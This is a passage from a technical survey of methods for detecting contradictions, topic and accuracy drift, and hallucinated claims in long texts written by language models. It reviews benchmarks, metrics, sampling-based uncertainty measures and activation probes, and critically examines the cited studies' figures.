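A model that reads the entire text has the question, the referents and all three prices in its input. *TVIR*, a 2026 study of systems that write illustrated research reports, takes this approach. Its judge counts the distinct contradictions in a report, ignoring citation problems, factual errors and loose terminology.

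A count of contradictions is hard to verify on its own, so it helps to require the conflicting passages too. PatternEval's judge has to identify both. In one task from *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains models on long inputs, the model lists every conflicting pair of articles in a document and is scored by the F1 of that list. When the passages are quoted, a program can search for the words, and a person can apply the definition to two short passages without rereading the whole text. But a list of conflicts doesn't show which claims the model compared, so an empty list may only mean that the model overlooked a conflict.

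Lin and colleagues tested whether models notice a conflict that is spread over many statements. They described a fictional map with as many relations as places, one more than it takes to fix every position, and made the relations contradictory. The model had to give the position of one place relative to another or report that the information was inconsistent. Across 380 samples, the share in which each model recognized the problem was:

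| Model | Contradictions recognized |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.9% |

The three weakest models, at the top of the table, are ordinary chat models, while the three best are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This makes sense because finding the conflict requires adding up distances around a loop. But every sample was contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The scores measure how often the models missed a contradiction, but not how often they would report one in a consistent map. All of these models are at least a year old.

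### Ordinary documents

Prose is harder, and newer models are far from perfect on it. A common test is ContraDoc, a collection of 891 news articles, Wikipedia texts and stories. Of these, 449 contain a planted sentence that conflicts with the rest of the document. The documents are short, averaging 37.5 sentences.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six recent models on these documents and on ROSCOE, a set of 755 reasoning chains, 89 of which people had marked as contradictory or incoherent. Five of the six are decision models, which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of free text. The sixth is GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty texts that a judge flags and the share of sound texts that it passes. Guessing scores 50%.

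| Judge | ContraDoc documents | ROSCOE reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 58.9% | 59.7% |
| clef (Cloudflare) | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 68.2% | 61.1% |
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 68.5% | 57.7% |
| Perplexity Decider | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 77.7% | 65.2% |

Perplexity's model came within three points of GPT-6 Sol on ContraDoc, and it cost less than 1% as much to run across both data sets. Both models were wrong on about half of the texts that at least one of them got wrong, so using one to check the other helps less than one might hope. Most errors by the weaker judges were missed contradictions. Jev overlooked 49% of the contradictory documents, and d1 overlooked 81%.

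Perplexity's model flagged 91% of the ContraDoc documents in which the conflicting sentence was added, but only 32% of those in which it replaced an existing sentence. Liu and colleagues don't explain this gap, but the Norvik text suggests a reason. If someone adds "Norvik bought three startups" to a text that still contains "Norvik bought two startups", the conflict is obvious because the two sentences are almost identical. If the new sentence replaces the old one, the only remaining sign is "Both make hospital software", and detecting the conflict requires inferring that "both" can't refer to three companies. A model's own mistakes may often look like the replacement case, because a text that gets a fact wrong may not contain the correct version anywhere. If so, the overall scores on ContraDoc are too optimistic.

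These judges answer only yes or no. A judge can therefore get credit for flagging a contradictory document when it has misread some innocent sentence. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, score the sentences that a model offers as evidence. If $E$ is the set of sentences that the data set marks as inconsistent and $\hat{E}$ is the set that the model returns, the scores for one document are

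$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E \subseteq \hat{E} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

Suppose the marked sentences are Norvik claims 1 and 4. A model that returns claims 3 and 4 does not get a hit, and its precision and recall are both 1/2. A model that returns all five claims gets a hit, but its precision is only 2/5. Contradictory documents that the model wrongly judges consistent count as zero. So if a model flags 60% of the contradictory documents and gets a hit in 80% of those, its overall hit rate is 48%.

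ContraDoc marks only the planted sentence in each document. Users need to see both conflicting sentences, but a model that returns both can't get a precision above 1/2. Tan and colleagues made a version with two marked sentences per document, but on the original data, low precision may only mean that the model returned both sentences.

The redact-and-retry method is meant to find more evidence of contradictions. The model reads the document and lists inconsistent sentences, then a program deletes those sentences and asks again until the model finds nothing more. A final call reviews the list and removes weak entries. With both GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this generally gave better evidence than asking once, taking a vote over several answers, or having the model criticize its own answer. It didn't make the models clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction, because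 a document that passes the first reading never gets a second. The method can also miss evidence when the model lists only one side of a conflict. Deleting that side removes the conflict, so the model has no reason to list the other side in later rounds.

### Long stories

ContraDoc's contradictions are planted, and its documents would fit on a few pages. Li and colleagues looked for contradictions that models produce themselves in long fiction. Their ConStory-Bench has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In 751 of them the model gets only a minimal plot idea, in 432 it continues an opening, in 422 it expands an outline, and in 395 it fills in the middle between a given beginning and ending. The errors fall into five categories with 19 subtypes:

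| Category | Subtypes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | 6 | Conflicting dates, a character in two places at once, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | 4 | Forgotten relationships, skills that come and go |
| World-building and setting | 3 | Broken rules of magic, a city that moves |
| Factual and detail consistency | 3 | Changed eye color, wrong names, numbers that don't match |
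| Narrative and style | 3 | Shifts in viewpoint, tone or style |

Some of these are not strictly contradictions. An abandoned plot element conflicts with no other passage, and a change of tone is neither true nor false.

The checker uses o4-mini to read the whole story with a separate prompt for each category and extract suspicious passages. The model then compares these passages in pairs and records the quotations, their positions and its reasoning. Comparing only suspicious passages keeps the number of pairs manageable, but any passage missed during extraction is never compared.

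To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88.4% of its flags were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, averaging 13.9% in the paper's table and 17.1% in its text. The novelists earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful reader would find.

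The same test casts doubt on the low error rates in the main results. The checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. For 14 of the 21 systems in the benchmark, it raised fewer than 0.36 flags per story, counting both real errors and false alarms. The true error rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones, because the checker also misses real errors and may raise more false alarms on stories full of planted errors than on ordinary ones.

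GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.520. LongAlign-13B, an older open model, had the highest, 3.664. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about 1,200 words long and GPT-5's about 9,000, so comparing raw counts would have been misleading.

Error counts rose roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation between the two was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so length predicts the number of errors much better for DeepSeek-V3.2, though the correlations don't show which model's errors rise faster. The number of pairs of claims that could conflict grows much faster than length, so error counts rose more slowly than one might expect. The real growth is steeper if the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

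For most of the subtypes that Li and colleagues analyze by position, the original fact appears on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the conflicting passage 34% to 49% of the way through. They write that the conflicting passages cluster between 40% and 60%, but only two of their seven averages for these passages are in that range. The average gap between the two passages is widest for geographical contradictions, at 31.0% of the story, and narrowest for confusions of viewpoint, at 4.7%.

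The wide gaps are weak evidence for their view that models lose track of facts over long distances, though the view may be true. Two passages picked at random from a story would on average be a third and two-thirds of the way through, a gap of 33%, and even the geographical contradictions are slightly closer together than that. Only the viewpoint confusions are much closer together. They arise within a page or two, so a checker could find most of them by reading a short stretch at a time.

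### Which claim is false

In a hard contradiction, at least one of the two claims is false. If one claim is the exact denial of the other, exactly one is false. Otherwise both may be false, as when a text gives the number of Norvik's purchases as two in one place and three in another, but the true number is four. ConStory-Bench treats the earlier passage as correct and the later one as the error. This is reasonable in fiction, where the author establishes the facts, but a report can easily get a number wrong at first and right later.

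A checker can also flag conflicts that aren't errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish an error from a deliberate surprise. Reports pose a similar problem when their sources disagree. "One newspaper counted two purchases and another counted three" is consistent, but a program that splits it into claims and leaves out the newspapers turns it into a contradiction.

A source can settle the matter if it covers the disputed point. Without one, the other claims in the text may help, provided that enough of them bear on the same facts. Lin and colleagues tried this with a method that gives every object a position $x$ on a line. Each statement that object $i$ comes before object $j$ adds a penalty of

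$$\max(0,\; 1 + x_i - x_j)$$

The penalty is zero if $i$ is at least one unit before $j$, and it grows as the order gets more wrong. The program shifts the positions to make the total penalty as small as it can, and statements that still don't fit are the likely errors. The method was tested on the true positions of US states, with some of the relations reversed at random. When only a few were reversed, it recovered almost the entire true order.

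Trusting the majority works when errors are random, because random errors rarely agree. A model's errors within one text often do agree, since each sentence depends on the ones before it. If a source lists two purchases but the model misreads it at the start and writes "three purchases" in four places and "two" in one, a method that trusts the majority will reject the correct number.

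## Measuring drift along a text

A text can drift without any two of its claims contradicting each other. Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What changes | Example | What would count as detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | The Norvik answer ends with investment advice | Finding the point after which the text no longer bears on the question |
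| Accuracy | A biography opens with correct facts and ends with invented ones | Checking every claim and showing that errors become more common later on |
| Meaning, through rewriting | "Norvik may have bought a rival" becomes "Norvik bought a rival" in a summary of a summary | Comparing each version with the original and finding what changed |
| The network's internal state | Activations move away from their starting values as the prompt grows | Measuring the movement and showing that it predicts errors |

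A method that detects one kind of drift may miss others, because a digression can be accurate and a text can become less accurate without changing subject.

### Distance from the opening

The usual tool for tracking the subject is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Deng, Ye and Xie (2026), in *HawkesLLM*, use it to define two distances for the text $x_t$ written at step $t$:

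$$D_t^{\text{global}} = 1 - \cos\big(z(x_t),\, z(x_0)\big) \qquad D_t^{\text{local}} = 1 - \cos\big(z(x_t),\, \bar z_t\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the embedding of a text, $x_0$ is the opening text, and $\bar z_t$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the earlier texts in the model's prompt at step $t$. Global drift is a text's distance from the opening, and local drift is its distance from the texts immediately before it.

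The two can differ widely. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, that the opening sentence points along (1, 0), and that each new sentence turns the direction by 10 degrees from the one before:

| Sentence after the opening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local drift | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Global drift | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.234 | 0.357 | 0.500 |

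An alarm set to go off when a single step exceeds 0.1 would never go off here. The six local values add up to only 0.09, because for small angles the distance grows with the square of the angle. If the turns alternated between left and right, the local values would be the same but the text would never get further than 0.015 from its opening, so local drift can't be used to measure global drift.

Deng and colleagues measured global and local drift in simulated news coverage of Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission. Their software chooses which type of outlet publishes next, and the open model Qwen2.5 writes a headline-length item based on at most three earlier ones. Global drift averaged 0.450 and local drift 0.185, and global drift was larger in every run. They interpret this as uncertainty accumulating while each step stays stable.

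Part of the gap probably comes from the setup. The opening is a real headline, while most of the later items' predecessors are Qwen's own writing, and the prompt restricts the model to those predecessors. That would put new items closer to their predecessors than to the opening even if no drift accumulated. An average over the whole run doesn't distinguish a gap that grows from one that was there early on.

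### Changed facts and changed subjects

Embedding distance is a poor test of whether the facts in a text have changed. "Norvik bought two startups in 2020" and "Norvik bought three startups in 2020" differ by one word, and number words appear in similar contexts, so the two embeddings are nearly identical. But the distance jumps when a report moves from Norvik's purchases to its staff, even if the user asked about both.

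One of the simulated cascades has both problems. Its items move from launch weather to technical data to business prospects as different outlets take over. The simulation was meant to produce this variety, but distance from the opening counts it as drift. About three hours in, a science outlet reports stable systems and "trajectory adjustments", as if the spacecraft were flying, yet at 70 hours engineers are still finishing pre-launch procedures. An embedding is unlikely to register this conflict because every item is about the same mission. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they did no fact-checking and that their embeddings come from the same model family as the text.

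There is firmer evidence in *When Less is More* (2026), a study of context compression. One model, the compressor, turns a passage into a small set of vectors, and a second model tries to rebuild the passage from them. The study scored the rebuilt text with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens and is therefore finer than one embedding per text. It also tested whether questions about precise relations in the passage still got the right answer. These are the results for Qwen3 compressors on web text, with vectors numbering a quarter of the original tokens:

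| Compressor size (parameters) | BERTScore | Relation questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.997 | 83% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.995 | 83% |
| 4 billion | 0.996 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 0.995 | 79% |
| 32 billion | 0.998 | 60% |

The largest compressor has the best BERTScore but did by far the worst on the questions. Choosing a compressor by BERTScore would therefore have favored the one that changed the most relations.

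### What rewriting distorts

*When Less is More* distinguishes two failures. In knowledge overwriting, the model replaces a fact in the source with its prior knowledge, so a passage that says Einstein was born in France is rebuilt to say Germany. In what the study calls semantic drift, the rebuilt text stays fluent and on topic but changes how the things it describes relate to each other. For example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes a sentence in which Thorin is funny and the dwarves are the exception.

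The questions cover seven dimensions of this second failure. The Norvik examples below are invented.

| Dimension | What shifts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main topic | The subject of the passage | A passage about Norvik becomes one about hospital software |
| Entity list | Who or what appears | One of the two startups disappears |
| Predicate exactness | The action | "Bought" becomes "invested in" |
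| Relation anchor | The link between statements | "After the office move" becomes "because of the office move" |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They" now means Norvik's managers instead of the startups |
| Role binding | Who did what to whom | The startup buys Norvik |
| Modifier scope | What a qualifier applies to | "All but the founders stayed" becomes "only the founders stayed" |

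This list is a useful checklist for comparing any summary with its source, since checking only for the right names and topic would miss most of these errors. The percentages apply more narrowly because the questions require answers copied exactly from the source. The study treats any departure from the original wording as a loss, so a harmless paraphrase may count as drift. The compressors also passed on vectors rather than written summaries, and they did so only once.

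Repeated rewriting doesn't always make a text worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows claims through a chain of models in which each one revises the previous one's text. Of all the transitions from one stage to the next, 54.6% corrected or weakened a claim, while 15.2% deleted a claim or corrupted a factual one. Longer chains had fewer hallucinations but lost more facts, a loss that comparing only the error rates of the first and last versions would have missed. The study matches claims between versions by embedding similarity, so some matches may be wrong.

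### Accuracy by position

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, asked whether models tend to state correct facts first and incorrect ones later. They had Llama 2 70B write 500 short biographies, split them into facts and checked each with the FActScore method. For a biography of $N$ facts, they look for the split point $k$ that best divides a mostly correct beginning from a mostly incorrect rest:

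$$\text{SD} = \max_k \; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported facts among the first } k}{k} + \frac{\text{unsupported facts among the rest}}{N-k}\right)$$

If 88% of the facts before the split are supported and 78% of the facts after it are unsupported, the score is 0.83. A score of 1 means that every correct fact comes before every incorrect one. The Llama 2 and GPT-4 biographies both averaged 0.78, although GPT-4 got more facts right.

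The formula picks the best split, which inflates that average. Take a biography of 47 facts, 21 of them supported. If the first fact is correct, which is likely when it gives the person's profession, a split right after it already scores (1 + 26/46)/2, or 0.78. Spataru and colleagues limited this effect by requiring several facts on each side of the split. With a minimum of three, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75. They also shuffled the labels of each high-scoring biography 1,000 times, and on average fewer than 2% of the shuffled versions scored as high as the original. So the pattern is real in a little under half of the biographies.

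Drift also starts early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts, and length had no correlation with the score or with the position of the split. The score combines drift into error with drift off topic, because the checker also marks facts as incorrect if they are true but irrelevant, such as "Mariah Carey is a singer" in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea.

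Later work has mostly measured the error rate at each position. The main result of Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) is that larger models start with fewer unsupported claims but get worse faster. The first two columns of figures below are Chakrabarti's, for long factual answers by the Qwen3 family, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model size | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
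|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

On these figures, errors become more common as the answer goes on, whatever the model's size. The largest model is the most reliable at both the start and the end, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. Its error rate has a large relative rise mainly because it starts low, and in percentage points the rise is no greater than for the 4-billion-parameter model.

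Image descriptions show the same tendency. In captions by the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found that 4.12% of the objects named in the first claim were not in the picture, compared with 17.92% in the fourth and later claims. But *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors towards the end of written answers, and its detectors performed no worse on later claims. It examined few long answers, which may partly explain the disagreement.

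Even where errors clearly become more frequent along a text, the cause is uncertain. A model may begin with the claims it is most likely to get right and make more errors as it continues, or earlier errors may cause later ones. Chakrabarti found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, with larger ratios in larger models. He used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to exclude topics on which the model has no information. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure event, so a lack of information about that event could still make both unsupported.

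His intervention is better evidence. He adjusted a small model's next-word probabilities wherever they diverged sharply from a stronger model's, and the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. So earlier word choices do affect later accuracy, although the stronger model may also have brought in knowledge that the small one lacked.

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more chances both to make mistakes and to catch them, so *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the accumulation of unchecked claims as a hypothesis. Testing it would require counting corrections as well as new claims, and varying how much the model verifies and when it stops.

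### Movement inside the network

An examiner with access to a model's activations can apply the same cosine distance to them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (*Shadows in the Attention*, 2025) gave six small open models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. In each of 15 rounds, they added a snippet of text to the prompt that was either relevant but partly wrong, or irrelevant. After each round, they compared the final layer's activations at the last token with those for the question alone.

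They report that hallucination and internal drift rise together and level off after five to seven rounds. Their published figures don't support this. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine distance fell from 0.155 to 0.115 with relevant snippets and from 0.139 to 0.067 with irrelevant ones. The hallucination rates were already between 78% and 96% in the first round, so they could not rise much. There is also something wrong with the scores. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have identical values on all ten reported text measures in rounds 7 and 15, and from round 7 on, all six models have the same BERTScore to four decimals. The scored text may have included the added snippets, which were the same for every model.

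Wei and colleagues also compared the models' attention, the weights a network gives to each token of its input, on a short original prompt and a longer one. The difference between the two sets of weights, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, settled near 0.69 in every model. The highest value this measure can take is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Because they padded the short prompt's weights with near-zeros to match the longer prompt, the two sets overlap less as the prompt grows, and the measure approaches its maximum whether the answers are right or wrong. This makes the plateau poor evidence for a threshold beyond which errors lock in, which is how they interpret it. A better test would hold prompt length fixed and compare how much the weights shift before correct and incorrect answers.

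### Turning points in a reasoning trace

Instead of measuring distance, an examiner can look for places where a trace could have gone another way. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, gives each token position $t$ in a finished trace a score:

$$u_t = H_t + (1 - m_t) + 0.5\,S_t$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and $m_t$ is the gap between the two most likely tokens. $S_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the average predictions in the five positions before $t$ and the five after it. The pivots are the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

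DRTC then estimates which earlier text mattered at each pivot. It cuts the trace into pieces of 16 tokens and, without changing the text, blocks the network's attention to one piece at a time, only at the pivot. Each piece gets a positive or negative score based on how far the next-token log-probabilities move along the direction from the first pivot's predictions to the last pivot's. Information from a blocked piece can still reach the pivot through the tokens in between, so the test may understate that piece's influence.

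In 24 traces from each of four small reasoning models, the top 5% of pieces carried roughly a quarter of the total influence. On 355 of 500 mathematics problems with one of these models, blocking the passage that the method associated with a pivot had more effect than blocking a random passage of equal length. The random passages were not matched for distance from the pivot, though, and nearby text often matters more. The ranking of pieces also depends heavily on the number of pivots, which is eight by default. Its median rank correlation with the default ranking was 0.34 with four pivots and 0.73 with twelve, where 1 would mean the same order. Nothing in the method shows that eight is the right number.

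A pivot marks a change of direction, which may be an improvement. If the model writes "Wait, that was wrong" in the Norvik trace and goes from three purchases back to two, DRTC may well put a pivot at the correction. If the model misread the source and wrote "three" with full confidence, there may be no pivot at the error.

### The choice of baseline

Each of these measures compares the text with something: the opening, the previous items, the source, the bare question or the trace's own next steps. Often nobody has recorded what the text was supposed to stay close to, and the verdict depends on what the examiner picks. Suppose that before answering, the model wrote itself a plan to cover Norvik's purchases and then their prospects. Claim 5, "Hospital software is a good investment", then gets four different verdicts:

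| Baseline | Verdict on claim 5 |
|---|---|
| The user's question | Drift, since the user asked only what Norvik bought |
| The model's plan | On plan |
| The source | Unsupported, since the source says nothing about returns |
| The earlier claims | Little change, since claim 2 was already about hospital software |

The natural baseline for measuring drift is the question when the reader wants an answer, and the source when the text is a summary. Comparing the text with the model's plan can show where the text departed from it, but the plan may already have drifted from the question, as it has here. The text's opening is the easiest baseline to obtain but the least reliable, because it may itself be wrong. If the Norvik answer begins by misreading the source as "three purchases" and repeats that number to the end, it shows no drift from its opening. If it corrected the number later, the correction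 would count as drift.

A cutoff also needs a baseline. A global drift of 0.45 is hard to interpret until the examiner knows how far apart the same embedding model places two unrelated texts, or two good texts on the same subject.

The Artemis II simulation shows that two measures of drift can lead to very different conclusions about the same runs. Besides measuring distance from the opening headline, Deng and colleagues compared each simulated item with real headlines that the same type of outlet published within 12 hours, or 24 if there were none. The simulation ended well away from its opening headline but got closer to the real coverage, with an average similarity of 0.636 over the whole run and 0.682 over the last fifth. The real coverage had probably moved on as well, in which case a simulation that kept repeating its opening headline would have matched it less well.

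## Estimating doubt when there is no evidence to check against

The Norvik text gives the price of the two startups as $40 million. That claim is consistent with the rest of the text and on topic, so an examiner without the source has no grounds to question it. The examiner can still estimate the model's doubt about the number, meaning how widely the model spread its probability over different answers.

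A model's doubt is a useful clue because models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, like an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. If the $40 million is a guess, the model could easily have written another price. This uncertainty can show up in the token probabilities, repeated samples, the model's answers to questions about its own text, and its activations.

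### Token probabilities

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use two of them as baselines. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability. Its entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the vocabulary $V$ at that point:

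$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

Suppose that after "They cost $" the model gives "15", "25", "40" and "60" a probability of 0.25 each. Whichever it picks, the perplexity is 4 and the entropy is 1.39. If it gives "40" a probability of 0.97 and picks it, the perplexity is 1.03.

The next word, "million", is almost certain in either case, so averaging over the claim would understate the doubt. Obeso and colleagues therefore score a name, date or number by its most uncertain token. Doubt that is only about wording is harder to handle. The model may have split its probability between "They cost" and "The deals were worth" while strongly favoring one price, and the probabilities alone don't separate doubt about wording from doubt about the fact.

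In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) look for patterns along the whole sequence of tokens. For each token, they record 20 log-probabilities, covering the chosen token and the top alternatives. They add five summary values, such as the chosen token's rank and the entropy among its competitors. A small recurrent network reads the sequence in both directions and produces one score for the response.

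HALT had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for faulty and for sound responses) of 0.670 on a pooled test set of ten kinds of task. The best detector that received only averages and similar statistics of the same sequence had 0.430, so the order of the numbers seems to matter. Response length, a possible shortcut, had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT. The network trained on four of the ten kinds of task, but Shapiro and colleagues used examples of all ten to choose its settings, so the other six weren't entirely new to it. HALT also doesn't identify which claim is at fault, so a high score for the Norvik answer wouldn't single out the price.

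### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the original one. Semantic entropy (Kuhn et al., 2023; developed further by Farquhar et al., 2024) groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they fall across the groups.

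Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long texts. They cut a text just before the item in question and let the model continue it ten times. In the Norvik text, an examiner would cut after "They cost" and might get these continuations:

| Meaning | Wordings | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | "$40 million" (twice), "$40m", "forty million dollars" | 4 |
| $25 million | "$25 million" (three times) | 3 |
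| $60 million | "$60 million", "60 million dollars" | 2 |
| Unknown | "an undisclosed sum" | 1 |

To form the groups, a judge model compares the continuations in pairs and links two of them if each implies the other. Every set of linked continuations becomes a cluster $c$, and its probability $p(c)$ is its share of the samples:

$$H^{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

If ten continuations fall into clusters of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is $-(0.4\log 0.4 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1)$, or 1.28. Ten continuations with one meaning would score 0, however differently the model phrased them, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. Linking can also put conflicting answers in the same cluster, as when the judge accepts both "$38 million" and "$42 million" as equivalent to "about $40 million".

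Semantic entropy measures doubt at a point in the text but ignores the wording there. Suppose the "three" in claim 4 was an unlucky draw, and nine of ten sampled continuations give two purchases. The semantic entropy is then only 0.33, so the claim looks reliable. SelfCheckGPT would do better here because it compares the samples with the original claim, and nine of them contradict it.

Repetition can also make agreement between samples misleading. If the answer about Norvik mentioned the $40 million again a page later, samples from that point would probably agree on it, because the model can copy the number from its own earlier sentence. The test should therefore use the first mention.

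For whole answers of several hundred words, clustering works poorly, since two long answers are rarely equivalent. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, use embeddings instead. They sample $N$ answers to a prompt, embed each one, and put the cosines between all pairs into a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. After dividing the table by $N$, they compute its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and show how many independent directions the answers cover. The semantic isotropy score is

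$$\mathcal{I} = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The score is 0 if all the embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are all at right angles. For two answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 0.29. At a similarity of 0.6, the score rises to 0.72.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the score explained 43% to 50% of the variation in factual accuracy between topics in biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the embedding model. LUQ, an older method that compares the samples claim by claim, explained 38%, and semantic entropy explained 16%. Scoring twenty answers of about 500 words took 1.8 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for LUQ, although both methods first have to generate the answers.

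The results depend more on the embedding model than Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. For Llama's answers on topics from the trivia set TriviaQA, their score explains between 0% and 27%, depending on the embedding model, while plain perplexity explains 9%. This contradicts their claim that the score beats every other method with every embedding model. For GPT-4.1 mini's answers on the same topics, the score explains 3% or less with ten of the thirteen embedding models. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4.1 mini's uniform style, which makes its answers look alike even when they are wrong. Open-ended questions may cause the opposite problem, since two accurate answers can make different points.

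### Asking the model about its own claim

Another option is to ask the model whether a sentence it wrote is right. Obeso and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. After the model answered a question, they quoted one sentence of the answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. They kept the whole conversation in the prompt so that it included whatever a pronoun in the sentence referred to.

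The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers and between 0.58 and 0.68 on sentences from long texts. The larger model did better. Training the models specifically for the task helped only a little, so poor prompting probably doesn't explain the weak results on long texts.

Part of the gap between short answers and long texts may come from how the questions were chosen. Obeso and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases, while the long texts had no such filter. Even so, an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68 is too low for a reader who wants to know which sentences of a report to distrust.

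### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to flag hallucinated entities (names, dates, numbers and citations) as the model writes. Entities suit this purpose because they occupy specific tokens, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of its sentence.

The training data came from long answers to more than 20,000 prompts about people, research topics, court cases and similar subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, identified the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so the probe learns to flag entities that are hard to confirm as well as false ones.

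They also audited the labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. Claude caught 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

For token $i$, the probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts by pushing every token of a hallucinated entity towards 1. It gradually shifts to requiring a high score on at least one token, since in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also adjusts the network itself through small additions to its weights.

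These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B. The health and mathematics questions played no part in training.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long health answers | Short trivia answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
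| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes perform best in every comparison, with the largest lead on long text. Some of that lead may come from the labels, because Claude labelled both the training and the test answers. A probe could score higher by learning to predict which entities Claude fails to confirm, which the other methods had no chance to learn. The mathematics result is less exposed to this problem because a judge compared the final answers with known solutions.

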